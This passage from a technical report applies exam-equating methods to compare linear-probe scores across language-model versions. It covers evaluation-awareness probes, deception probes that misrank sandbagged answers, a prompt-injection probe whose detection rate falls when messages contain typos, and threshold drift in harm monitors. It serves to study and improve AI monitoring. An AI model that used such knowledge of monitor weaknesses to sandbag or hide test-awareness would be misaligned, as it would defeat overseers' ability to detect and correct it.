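A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested from the first wording, and less aware from the third. Of the 36 wordings, 21 give a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Correlations over four points are usually noisy, so Noël recalculated each wording's slope on random halves of the test prompts. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the halved sample, so the slopes are largely a stable result of the wording.

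The directions also differ between wordings, with an average cosine of 0.37 (an angle of about 68°). Directions from the same wording but different task texts are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995.

Differences between models account for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one wording and one set of items, Eρ² is 0.018 and Φ is 0.014. Unlimited test items would raise Eρ² only to 0.021, which implies that the model × wording interaction has about 47 times the variance of the models themselves. Unlimited wordings, with the same number of items, would raise Eρ² to 0.541.

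A low Eρ² can also mean that the models hardly differ, even if the measurement error is small, so Brennan recommends reporting the error variances along with the coefficients. Here the error is large. Switching between the wordings in the table moves the 7B model's score by 0.087, while the four models' scores, averaged over all wordings, span only 0.023.

These figures come from four models in one family, and they differ in other families. Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. Both positive and negative correlations appeared again, but the models' share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, with Eρ² of 0.067 and 0.263 respectively. In OLMo-2, 83% of the wordings gave a positive correlation. The 36 wordings are a designed set, so they may vary more or less than the prompts researchers would write on their own. These results don't establish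 whether models represent being tested.

### The dispute over model size

Noël's results bear on a published disagreement in which both sides follow a method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). That paper studied a single Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Even within that model, probe AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 across six sets of training prompts.

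*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 15 models from four families and reported that the score grows with model size as a power law. It left out the Qwen family, where the score did not grow, and cited reports that benchmark data had leaked into Qwen's training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion.

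Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, because both published correlations lie within the range found across the 36 wordings. Wording could have caused the disagreement, but it probably didn't, because both teams appear to have built their probes from the same 203 questions, released by Nguyen and colleagues. Their main analyses share no models, and on Qwen 2.5, which Chaudhary and colleagues report in an appendix, both teams find that the score doesn't rise steadily with size. Much of the dispute is therefore about which model families to count.

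Undocumented processing steps may explain some of the rest. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to drop blank tokens. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. Chaudhary and colleagues likewise found that one model's score depended heavily on the chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. Noël could apply only one correction to their scaling result, for the advantage of picking the best of many layers. The result still held, though the correlation with model size fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

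Researchers still use the single-wording design. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites the scaling result and probes six models with 16 prompt pairs that contrast talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. The pooling rule matters in this study too. A probe on the middle layers of Nemotron3-49B barely separates tests from ordinary use at the last token, but does separate them when it averages over all tokens.

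### Why equating cannot remove the dependence on wording

Equating replaces a model's scores using an increasing function, which leaves AUROC unchanged, so every number in the table above would stay the same.

Equating also fails when the models are treated as examinees and the wordings as test forms. Under the first wording in the table, the 7B model scores highest and the 0.5B model lowest, but under the third, the 0.5B model scores highest, so no increasing function can convert the first row to the scale of the third. Across all 36 wordings, the rankings barely agree, at 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1.

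Subtracting each wording's average removes the effects that raise or lower all the models together. These effects are the whole difference between Φ and Eρ², so removing them perfectly would raise reliability only from 0.014 to 0.018 in Noël's main data. A conversion that also stretches the scale could correct for wordings that spread the models further apart, but it would not remove the reversals.

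Averaging over many wordings helps. Noël calculates that researchers need about nine wordings to reach an Eρ² of 0.80, a conventional standard, if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. OLMo-2's own variances give ten. With the variances measured on Qwen2.5, no number of wordings reaches 0.80 without more test items. An analysis that treats the two halves of each wording separately puts the requirement at 56 announcements of a test. Ten wordings is therefore closer to a minimum than a target, and Noël recommends publishing the score for each one because an average hides the spread.

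Developers could instead agree on a single standard wording, which Brennan calls fixing a facet. In the writing example, fixing the three topics raises Eρ² from 0.74 to 0.88, but the scores then describe only how people write on those three topics. Scores from a single wording may be enough for a developer who will always run the same probe. They don't support the claim that one model is more aware of being tested than another, because people will understand that claim as independent of the wording.

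Noël compared models of different sizes, but successive versions of one model may differ less in how they respond to wording. Heidari and colleagues built probe directions at three stages of Olmo3's later training and found them nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to these, with cosines of 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. These figures come from a single contrast, so they can't establish the size of the version × wording interaction, but they suggest it may be smaller between neighbouring checkpoints than between a base model and its fine-tuned successor.

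### Floors and ceilings

Differences in wording between the test prompts can also produce high probe scores, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. In the Situational Awareness Dataset, the prompts labelled as testing are artificial multiple-choice questions and those labelled as deployment are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier that only counts words, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Nguyen and colleagues had checked for superficial cues using prompt length and special characters, but not vocabulary. Those checks gave only 0.584 and 0.598, and they concluded that their probe was detecting something meaningful.

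The score of 0.993 isn't a fair one for the probes to beat, because the word counter, unlike the probes, learned from the test set's labels. Noël ran a second control that is a closer comparison, keeping Manek's training questions and procedure but randomly flipping the sign of each question's contribution, so that the resulting direction has no information about evaluation. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the values Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code contains two prompt formats, and none of the four models clearly beat the control under both. Random directions scored only 0.517 in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but that study tested them at one layer, and picking the best of 24 to 36 layers makes a high score by chance much more likely.

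Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of check into a general rule. Every probe score gets a floor, which is how well a predictor can do from a stated set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is how well it can do from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

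One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. On one dataset, its probe has an R² (the share of variance it predicts) of 0.81, but simple inputs alone give 0.60, so the probe recovers 57% of the headroom. On another dataset, the probe's R² is only 0.57, but simple inputs give 0.13, so it recovers a similar 52%.

The rule can reverse the interpretation of a falling score. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier data. The raw probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which alone would suggest a worse representation. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, but the model still extracted as large a share of the available information as before.

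For language models, Garg computed floors from the text alone. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations have accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier using only short word sequences from the conversations gets 0.92 to 0.98. Probes for whether a statement is true exceed their floor by much more. They reach 0.97 when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, while the text classifier is at chance. The ceiling is usually unknown for language models, so Garg sets it to 1, which makes these normalised scores approximate.

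Garg's normalisation has limited use for comparing model versions. The floor and ceiling depend on the prompts, so they are the same for all versions tested on the same set. Normalising therefore adjusts every version's score by the same two numbers and leaves the versions in the same order. The method helps when the test set changes, for instance after a developer replaces leaked prompts. It applies to a probe's accuracy over a whole dataset, so it cannot convert the reading on a single prompt.

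### Typos and reversed scores

A probe's reading on a single prompt can change for trivial reasons. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that an ordinary typo rotates the vector a probe reads by 43° to 56° at the mistyped token, although the model's answer stays largely the same. The effect falls below 15% within about ten tokens. With about three typos per message, the detection rate of a probe for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) fell by 12 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

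Recalibrating the scores did not close this gap because the typos had changed the order of the prompts, and recalibration keeps that order. Equating can't change AUROC for the same reason. David and colleagues cut the loss to 0.6 points by adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activations there, a few tokens past the last typo. Combining readings from many positions nearly eliminated the loss when the typos were in one place, but the loss was still about 3.8 points when they were spread through the message. So if one model version has a last-token probe and the next has an averaging probe, the two probes will differ in reliability on ordinary, badly typed messages.

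Averaging over wordings or choosing a better token assumes that the probes measure one property. That assumption can fail badly for deception probes. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and released the responses it had used. Probes on five smaller open models given the same responses average 0.88 to 0.91 when the training and test examples come from the same dataset, but 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, when they come from different datasets.

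The result is worst for probes trained on deceptive role-play and tested on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Their AUROCs run from 0.157 to 0.273 across the five models, so they usually rate the honest answer as more deceptive than the sandbagged one. One likely reason is that the role-play data are free dialogue, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Even in the smallest model, a probe trained on the sandbagging data separates honest from sandbagged answers almost perfectly, which suggests that the text contains an easy cue. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* similarly reports that removing text that gave the behaviour away lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points across tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias.

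The results on small models don't refute Apollo's on the large one, and the small models were given answers that another model had written. But two "deception" probes that rank the same examples in opposite orders don't meet the same-construct requirement, and equating their scores would preserve the reversal. Multiplying the scores by −1 raises the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong, and could use those examples to train a better probe.

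## Linear and equipercentile equating of probe scores

Even when two probes rank prompts in much the same order, a researcher needs a rule for converting one set of scores into the other. The oldest equating rules use only the score distributions. In the simplest case, the researcher runs the same prompts through both model versions and chooses the conversion that makes the old scores match the new ones in mean, spread or whole distribution.

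### Three conversion rules

Let *x* be a score from the old version and *y* the equivalent score in the new one. Scores from the old version have mean μ_X and standard deviation σ_X, and scores from the new version have mean μ_Y and standard deviation σ_Y.

Mean equating adds the same amount to every score:

*y* = *x* + (μ_Y − μ_X)

Linear equating also adjusts the spread, so that a score keeps its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

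*y* = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(*x* − μ_X)

Equipercentile equating matches ranks:

*y* = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x*))

*F*(*x*) is the share of prompts that score *x* or less in the old version, *G* is the same function for the new version, and *G*⁻¹ converts a share into a score on the new version's scale. A score at the 80th percentile in the old version therefore becomes the score at the 80th percentile in the new one.

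*equate Package Vignette*, the guide to a free software package for equating, explains that equating methods differ in what they assume about the gap between the two scales. Mean equating assumes the gap is the same everywhere. Linear equating lets it grow or shrink at a constant rate along the scale, and equipercentile equating lets it vary freely.

Suppose a developer has set an alarm threshold of 2.4, the 99th percentile of the scores on a set of benign prompts, so that 1% of the prompts raise a false alarm. These scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After an update, the scores on the same prompts have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1.2 and a 99th percentile of 3.8.

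| Rule | Calculation | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 2.4 | 2.40 |
| Regression, with a correlation of 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 × 2.4 | 2.80 |
| Mean equating | 2.4 + 0.5 | 2.90 |
| Linear equating | 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.4 | 3.38 |
| Equipercentile equating | the new 99th percentile | 3.80 |

Only the last threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%. The linear rule fails to do so because the distribution has changed in shape as well as in mean and spread. The 99th percentile was 2.4 standard deviations above the mean and is now 2.75 above it. If the new 98th percentile is 3.4, the linear threshold flags about 2% of benign prompts.

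Regression violates the symmetry requirement, and it also does worse because it predicts a prompt's new score instead of finding the equivalent score on the new scale. It multiplies the slope of the linear rule by the correlation between the two sets of scores, which gives the best prediction of the new score for a prompt that used to score 2.4. Prompts with extreme scores in one version tend to have less extreme scores in the other, so the prediction is closer to the mean than the score from the linear rule.

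The same formulas convert individual scores. The prompt from the start of this report scored 1.2 in the old version and 2.0 in the new one. If it belongs with these benign prompts, the linear rule converts 2.0 to (2.0 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.25 on the old scale. Almost all of its apparent rise is then a change that the benign prompts share, though we can't tell from the scores whether the model or the readout caused that change.

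Shire and Kim tested the linear formula on real updates for a different purpose, to explain changes in false-alarm rates. They applied the formula to the old scores of benign prompts and compared the resulting false-alarm rate with the real one. The predicted and real changes agreed to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons (nine updates at seven layers each). With mean equating, they agreed this closely in 46 of the 63.

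In most of those comparisons, however, the false-alarm rate had barely changed. Among the 22 where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the linear formula succeeded in 17 and mean equating in nine. Shire and Kim also took the new mean and standard deviation from the same prompts on which they measured the false-alarm rate, which gave both rules an advantage that a forecast would not have.

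The linear rule also failed almost completely when Shire and Kim applied it to another kind of detector, which scores a prompt by its similarity to other prompts. On a Qwen2.5 model, the converted threshold caught at most 0.3% of harmful prompts at layers 4 to 26. Psychometricians have long recommended the linear rule only for distributions with similar shapes. Moses notes that it gives nearly the same result as the equipercentile rule in that case.

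### Error in the tail

With 500 benign prompts, only about five lie above the 99th percentile, and the equipercentile threshold depends almost entirely on where those few scores happen to fall. The standard error of equating measures this uncertainty. It is the standard deviation of the converted score over repeated random samples of prompts. For a threshold at the new version's own percentile, it is approximately

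√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *g*

where *p* is the share of prompts above the threshold, *n* is the number of prompts and *g* is the density of scores at that point. The density is very low in the tail, which makes the error large. In the example, if the tail thins out steadily from 3.4 at the 98th percentile to 3.8 at the 99th and beyond, the standard error with 500 prompts is about 0.26. At the median it is only about 0.07. A full equating adds the error in the old version's percentile, but the two errors partly cancel because the same prompts supply both.

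The uncertainty is easier to judge as a false-alarm rate. If a developer sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of 500 benign scores, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 0.3% and 2.0% in 95% of samples. For 1,000 prompts and a target rate of 1%, Shire and Kim give a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.1 percentage points would take about 10,000 prompts.

Exam equating has the same problem at the ends of the scale. In one conversion in *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026), the standard error is 0.81 points at a score of 0 and 0.41 at a score of 16. Sample-size advice from exam equating can therefore mislead a developer who cares only about a threshold. For example, *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a simulation from Cambridge Assessment, treats 500 candidates per form as a large sample, but it evaluates the methods mainly by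 their average error over the whole scale.

The linear rule uses every prompt to estimate two means and two standard deviations, so it is much more stable. If the scores are roughly normal and correlate at 0.85, its standard error at the threshold is about 0.07 with 500 prompts. But its threshold is 0.42 too low on average, and adding prompts doesn't reduce that bias. In this example the linear rule would come closer to the correct threshold than the equipercentile rule only with fewer than about 200 prompts.

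But a developer doesn't know the true 99th percentile and sees only two estimates that differ by 0.42. With 500 prompts, that difference is about 1.6 times the equipercentile standard error, so it could be due to chance. With 5,000 prompts, it is about five times the standard error, and the developer can be confident that the linear rule is wrong.

Examiners smooth the distributions to get some of the stability of the linear rule without assuming that both have the same shape. Moses describes two common methods. Log-linear presmoothing replaces each observed distribution with a smooth one that has the same mean, standard deviation and as many other features of its shape as the examiner chooses. Cubic spline postsmoothing smooths the conversion curve instead of the distributions. Both methods reduce random error but add some bias.

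The kernel method replaces each observed score *x*ᵢ with a small bell curve of width *h*, called the bandwidth, and adds up the curves. This widens the distribution, so the method also pulls the scores towards the mean to keep the standard deviation the same. The smoothed version of *F*(*x*) is the average over all prompts of

Φ((*x* − *a* *x*ᵢ − (1 − *a*)μ_X) / (*a* *h*)), with *a* = σ_X/√(σ_X² + *h*²)

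where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a small bandwidth, the result is close to ordinary equipercentile equating. As the bandwidth grows, both smoothed distributions approach normal curves with the original means and standard deviations, and matching the percentiles of two normal curves gives the linear formula. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) accordingly treats linear equating as a limiting case of the kernel method. In the example, increasing the bandwidth from near zero would move the threshold from about 3.8 towards 3.38, and the developer would gain precision but let through more false alarms.

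Exam scores are whole numbers, so examiners also need smoothing to convert a score of 28 on one form into, say, 27.6 on another. Probe scores are already continuous, so they don't need this step. However, they have no upper limit, whereas exams have a maximum score that the equipercentile rule can match across forms. Harmful prompts often score higher than every benign prompt. Equipercentile equating on benign prompts can't convert those scores, and the linear rule converts them without any evidence about that part of the scale. Researchers who want to compare scores on harmful prompts therefore have to include harmful prompts when fitting the conversion.

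### Normalisation and calibration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already use several of these conversions under other names. Z-scoring subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If a researcher z-scores both versions on the same prompts, linear equating matches the scores that have equal z-scores. Quantile normalisation replaces each score with the value at the same rank in a reference distribution, which is equipercentile equating. According to Shire and Kim, Berlin (2026) does something similar for a security detector by fitting a new conversion between scores and false-alarm rates on benign samples at each release, so that a threshold keeps its meaning.

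Equating mainly adds attention to where the data come from. The formulas assume that both versions are scored on the same prompts, or on two random samples from one population. Developers often normalise each version on its own live traffic instead, and that traffic may change between releases. Shire and Kim simulated this by setting the new version's threshold at the same rank among its traffic scores as the old threshold had among the old version's. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the false-alarm rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the extra harmful prompts filled the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. The false-alarm rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

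Calibration has a different aim. It uses labelled examples to turn a score into the probability that the input has the label. Platt scaling fits two numbers, *A* and *B*, in

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*As* + *B*)))

and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. If both versions are well calibrated on the same mix of prompts, a reading of 0.8 means the same thing in each: 80% of the prompts with that reading are harmful. This puts both versions on a common scale, but it is a scale of evidence for a label and doesn't measure how much of the property is present. A request for help with a phishing email and one for help making a nerve agent may both get 0.99, because both are clearly harmful.

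A calibrated reading can also rise because the probe has become better at separating the two classes. Suppose benign and harmful scores follow normal curves of the same width, with the harmful mean two standard deviations above the benign mean in the old version and three above it in the new one. In a balanced set, a typical harmful prompt's calibrated probability of being harmful then rises from 88% to 99%. Its rank moves only from the 74th percentile to the 75th, so equipercentile equating would convert its new score to almost exactly its old one. The higher calibrated reading reflects stronger evidence, but a researcher who mistook it for a measure of intensity would conclude that the prompt had become more harmful.

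The probabilities depend on the share of prompts that are harmful, so the same 88% would become 7% in traffic where 1% of prompts are harmful. They also depend on the type of prompt. Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and tested them on another benchmark, OR-Bench. With a threshold of zero, the score at which the estimated probability of harm is one half, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful.

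Shire and Kim warn against confusing two meanings of "calibrated". Developers call a threshold calibrated when it produces the intended false-alarm rate. This kind of calibration requires only benign prompts and does not show whether the predicted probabilities are right. Duan records calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, separately from detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.

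### Checking the conversion on different kinds of prompt

Even within one model, the same score can mean different things for different kinds of prompt. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. One conversion still works for both sets if toxic OR-Bench prompts score lower than unsafe XSTest prompts by the same amount in both model versions. It fails when the update changes the scores of one kind of prompt more than another's.

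Dorans and Holland designed their measure of population invariance to detect this. The researcher fits a conversion *e*(*x*) on all the prompts and a separate conversion *e*_g(*x*) on each group *g*, then calculates the root mean square difference at score *x*:

RMSD(*x*) = √(Σ *w*_g [*e*_g(*x*) − *e*(*x*)]²) / σ_Y

Here *w*_g is the group's share of the prompts. A second measure, REMSD, averages the squared differences over all scores and then takes the square root, giving one number for the whole scale.

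Suppose the benign prompts in the example are 50% code, 30% chat and 20% foreign-language text. In the old version, each group's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the update affects each group differently.

| Prompts | New mean | New standard deviation | Linear conversion of 2.4 | Difference from 3.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.84 | −0.54 |
| Chat | 0.50 | 1.10 | 3.14 | −0.24 |
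| Foreign-language | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4.25 | +0.87 |
| All | 0.50 | 1.20 | 3.38 | 0 |

The RMSD at the threshold is 0.47 standard deviations, and the REMSD is 0.34. A single threshold of 3.38 lies 2.9 standard deviations above the mean for code but only 1.7 for foreign-language prompts. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, this threshold would flag about 0.2% of the code and 4.4% of the foreign-language prompts, so users who write in other languages would get most of the false alarms.

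Examiners traditionally ignore differences between conversions that are smaller than half a unit of the reported score, since rounding would usually remove them. Probe scores have no such unit, so a developer would have to decide what change in the false-alarm rate is acceptable and derive a tolerance for score differences from that. Averaging can also hide the largest difference between groups, so Moses also reports comparisons between pairs of groups. In the example, the conversions for code and foreign-language prompts differ by 1.41, or 1.2 standard deviations.

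A small group's conversion will differ somewhat from the overall conversion by chance. Researchers did not know how much noise the two measures contained, so von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008) derived standard errors for both in the linear case in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*. In the example, 100 foreign-language prompts would give the conversion at the threshold a standard error of about 0.17, so a difference of 0.87 from the overall conversion is too large to be due to chance.

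A large RMSD is stronger evidence against an equating than a small RMSD is for it. *Anchor Test Type and Population Invariance* found that equating with shared questions of the wrong content gave very similar conversions across groups, even though the equating was unsound. Similarly, if two probes both responded mostly to prompt length, their scores might convert the same way for code, chat and foreign-language text without measuring harmfulness in any of them.

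### Chains of releases

A developer who links each release to the previous one can convert a score from the fifth version to the first version's scale by applying four conversions in turn. Each conversion adds error. If every link has a standard error of 0.1, the slopes are close to 1 and each link uses a new sample of prompts, nine links have a combined standard error of 0.3, because the combined standard error of independent links grows with the square root of their number. Errors in the same direction grow faster, so a bias of 0.1 at every link adds up to 0.9 after nine. Repeatedly using a slightly wrong conversion rule can therefore cause more error than using small samples.

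If the developer uses the same prompts for every link, however, the chain adds no error at all. Write *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ for the distributions of the scores in three versions. The chained equipercentile conversion from the first to the third is

*F*₃⁻¹(*F*₂(*F*₂⁻¹(*F*₁(*x*)))) = *F*₃⁻¹(*F*₁(*x*))

When the links in a chain use the same prompts, the middle version cancels out of the equipercentile conversion, and its mean and standard deviation cancel out of the linear one. The chain then has to agree with a direct link on those prompts, apart from a small discrepancy that smoothing can leave, so comparing the two doesn't test the equating. Errors accumulate when the prompts change between links, for example because old ones have leaked into training data or users have started asking about different things.

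A useful check is therefore to run a fresh set of prompts through the first and latest versions and compare this direct link with the chain. If the chain has a standard error of 0.3 and the direct link has one of 0.1, their difference has a standard error of about 0.32. A difference of 0.4 would be unremarkable, but one of 0.9 would show that the chain had drifted or that the conversion differs between the old and new prompts. Fitting both links separately on each kind of prompt would help distinguish these two explanations.

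Moses cites a study that found drift in the scales of both the verbal and mathematics sections of the SAT between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT programme linked each new form to four old ones, so that no single faulty link could distort the scale and an odd result would stand out. Drift is worse when a programme issues many forms and equates each one on few people. A developer who links dozens of checkpoints on a few hundred prompts each is in the same position. But a developer who keeps the weights can run the first version again at any time, whereas examiners can seldom reuse an old form because candidates may have seen the questions.

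Linking the latest version directly to the first also gives the correlation between their scores, which may be low even when every link in a chain has a high one. The equating formulas don't use the correlation, so they produce a conversion between any two sets of numbers, including random ones. Suppose the scores of neighbouring versions correlate at 0.95 and each release changes the prompts' relative scores independently of the last. The first and fourth versions then correlate at 0.86, and the first and sixth at 0.77. According to Moses, Dorans recommends aligning the scales of two different tests only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or more, the point at which a regression on one test halves the uncertainty about the other. Every link in the chain easily meets that standard, but only the second and third versions correlate well enough with the first for the developer to convert their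 scores to its scale.

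## Anchor prompts

Researchers can fit the conversion only on anchor prompts, whose true level they have reason to think is constant across model versions, and then apply it to the prompts they want to compare. This keeps the conversion from removing a real change that all the compared prompts share. Examiners use shared questions in a similar way and have closely studied the method's assumptions.

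### Equating through an anchor test

In the non-equivalent groups with anchor test design, group P takes form X, group Q takes form Y, and both groups take the anchor. Nobody in Q takes X, so the examiner has to estimate how Q would have done on it.

Suppose P averages 60 on X and 12 on the anchor, while Q averages 65 on Y and 14 on the anchor. The standard deviation is 15 on each form and 4 on the anchor, and form and anchor scores correlate at 0.8 in both groups. Q averages two points higher on the anchor. The examiner needs to convert that difference into points on form X, and three standard methods give different answers.

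| Method | Value of one anchor point | Q's expected mean on X | Y is harder by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | 0.8 × 15/4 = 3.00 | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| Chained linear | 15/4 = 3.75 | 67.5 | 2.5 |
| Levine | 15/(0.8 × 4) = 4.69 | 69.4 | 4.4 |

The formulas follow *equate Package Vignette*, which also lists the assumptions behind each method.

Chained linking converts X scores to the anchor scale using group P's data, then converts anchor scores to the Y scale using group Q's data. It assumes that each conversion would be the same in the other group. Each conversion can be linear or equipercentile.

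Post-stratification sorts people by anchor score. It assumes that people with the same anchor score would have the same distribution of scores on form X in either group, and likewise on form Y. The examiner can then reweight each group's scores to estimate how one combined population would do on both forms. *Poststratification Equating Based on True Anchor Scores* (2013) notes that Tucker's method is the linear version. It assumes only that the regression line of form scores on anchor scores, and the scatter around that line, are the same in both groups.

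Levine's method assumes that true scores (scores without measurement error) on the form and the anchor correlate perfectly and have the same linear relationship in both groups. It also assumes that the measurement error is the same size in both groups. Error in the anchor scores flattens Tucker's regression line, so Tucker's method gives the group difference less weight than Levine's does.

Moses reports that chained and post-stratification equating agree when the anchor correlates perfectly with the forms, or when both groups have the same anchor scores. As the table shows, a correlation of 1 makes the three multipliers equal, and when the groups don't differ on the anchor, the multipliers have no effect. Otherwise, post-stratification tends to have less total error when the groups are similar, and chained equating tends to have less when they are not. Sinharay and Holland (2009), in *The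 Missing Data Assumptions of the Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test (NEAT)*, tested three methods on datasets that each satisfied only one method's assumptions, and found chained equating somewhat more satisfactory overall. But Holland, von Davier and colleagues (2006), in *Testing the Untestable Assumptions of the Chain and Poststratification Equating Methods*, point out that ordinary exam data can't show which method is right, because the scores needed to check don't exist.

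### Linking two model versions through anchors

A developer would need these methods in full only if the old version were no longer available. Suppose the developer still has its probe scores on last year's traffic, along with the new version's scores on this year's. The two sets of prompts are non-equivalent groups, and a fixed small text classifier could serve as the anchor test by scoring both. The classifier's scores might correlate only modestly with the probe's, and the three methods would then disagree widely.

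When both versions still run, the researcher can give them the same anchor prompts. Each version is then a group with a single member, so there is no correlation within a group and no way to calculate Tucker's or Levine's adjustment. The reasoning carries over, but in reverse. Anchor questions have a fixed difficulty, so a change in scores on them reflects the candidates. Anchor prompts have a fixed true level, so a change in their scores reflects the readout. (The "anchors" in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* are reference examples, which define shared coordinates for activations and don't fix the scale of the scores.)

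Suppose the anchor prompts have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the old version, and a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.25 in the new one. The target prompts, which the researcher wants to compare, rise from an average of 1.0 to 2.2. Linear equating on the anchors converts a new score *y* to the old scale as

*x* = 0.2 + (1.0/1.25)(*y* − 0.7)

so 2.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4. The gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4, and the link attributes the other 0.8 to the readout.

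This is correct only if the anchors kept their true mean and spread. If they truly rose by 0.3 on the old scale, a new score of 0.7 corresponds to 0.5 rather than 0.2, the target average converts to 1.7, and the real gap is 0.7. The link understates the gap by however much the anchors truly rose. If the anchors had instead fallen by 0.4, the gap of 0.4 would disappear, and a researcher could report that break-even figure alongside the result. A true change in spread also affects the gap, which would be 0.52 if the anchors' true standard deviation had grown to 1.1.

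Using more anchors reduces the random error. If scores are roughly normal and correlate at 0.85 between versions, 20 anchors give the converted average a standard error of about 0.19, so a gap of 0.4 is barely distinguishable from zero. With 200 anchors, the standard error is about 0.06.

### A miniature of the test

Moses repeats the usual advice that an anchor should be a miniature of the whole test. It should cover the same content at about the same average difficulty, though its spread of difficulty can differ. It should have at least 20 questions or a fifth of the test's length. If the anchor is a separate section, candidates mustn't be able to tell which section it is, because they might not try as hard on it.

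Anchor prompts should match the target prompts in length, language, system prompt and chat formatting, and should have similar average probe scores. They should also vary in wording, because Noël found that different wordings changed how models ranked. Disguising anchors matters most when probing for evaluation awareness, because an anchor that looks like a stock benchmark question may itself suggest a test.

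But the more closely an anchor resembles the target prompts, the more likely its score is to change when theirs do. If a new version has become better at spotting tests, scores on anchors modelled on realistic test scenarios will probably rise too. Scores on simple sums probably won't, but sums have so little in common with the target prompts that a conversion fitted on them may not apply to those prompts. Exams largely avoid this conflict because a question stays the same however much the candidates improve.

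### Candidate anchors

The obvious anchors for a truth or deception probe are simple statements whose truth doesn't change, such as "Paris is the capital of France". But the probe reads how the model represents these statements, which can change. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes on an unmodified Qwen3-14B, using statements about cities, numbers, translations and general knowledge. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on synthetic documents about an unrelated trait, such as concern for animal welfare, and applied the same probes to them. In chat format, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.899.

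For the worst of the four traits, AUROC was 0.835 in chat format but 0.968 for statements without chat formatting. The update affected bare statements much less, so they would have been poor anchors for chat prompts. The fall in AUROC also means that some statements changed rank, which equating can't undo.

Fixed transcripts, which each version reads instead of generating its own, suit probes for properties of a text, such as whether a speaker in it is lying. It's better to take them from an unrelated model, because the old version's style would be more familiar to it than to its successor. Even then, the scores show how each version represents someone else's lie. A new version may separate its own words from other people's more sharply than the old one did, in which case a link between the versions' scores fitted on these transcripts would not carry over to the model's own answers.

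Researchers can also tell each version to answer honestly and then to lie. The two resulting scores give a low point and a high point, which fix the scale's zero and unit. But the distance between them depends on how well each version follows the instruction. If developers have trained the new version not to lie, it may comply only partly, and the distance might shrink from 2.0 to 1.0. Converting the new version's scores to the old scale would then double every other difference between them.

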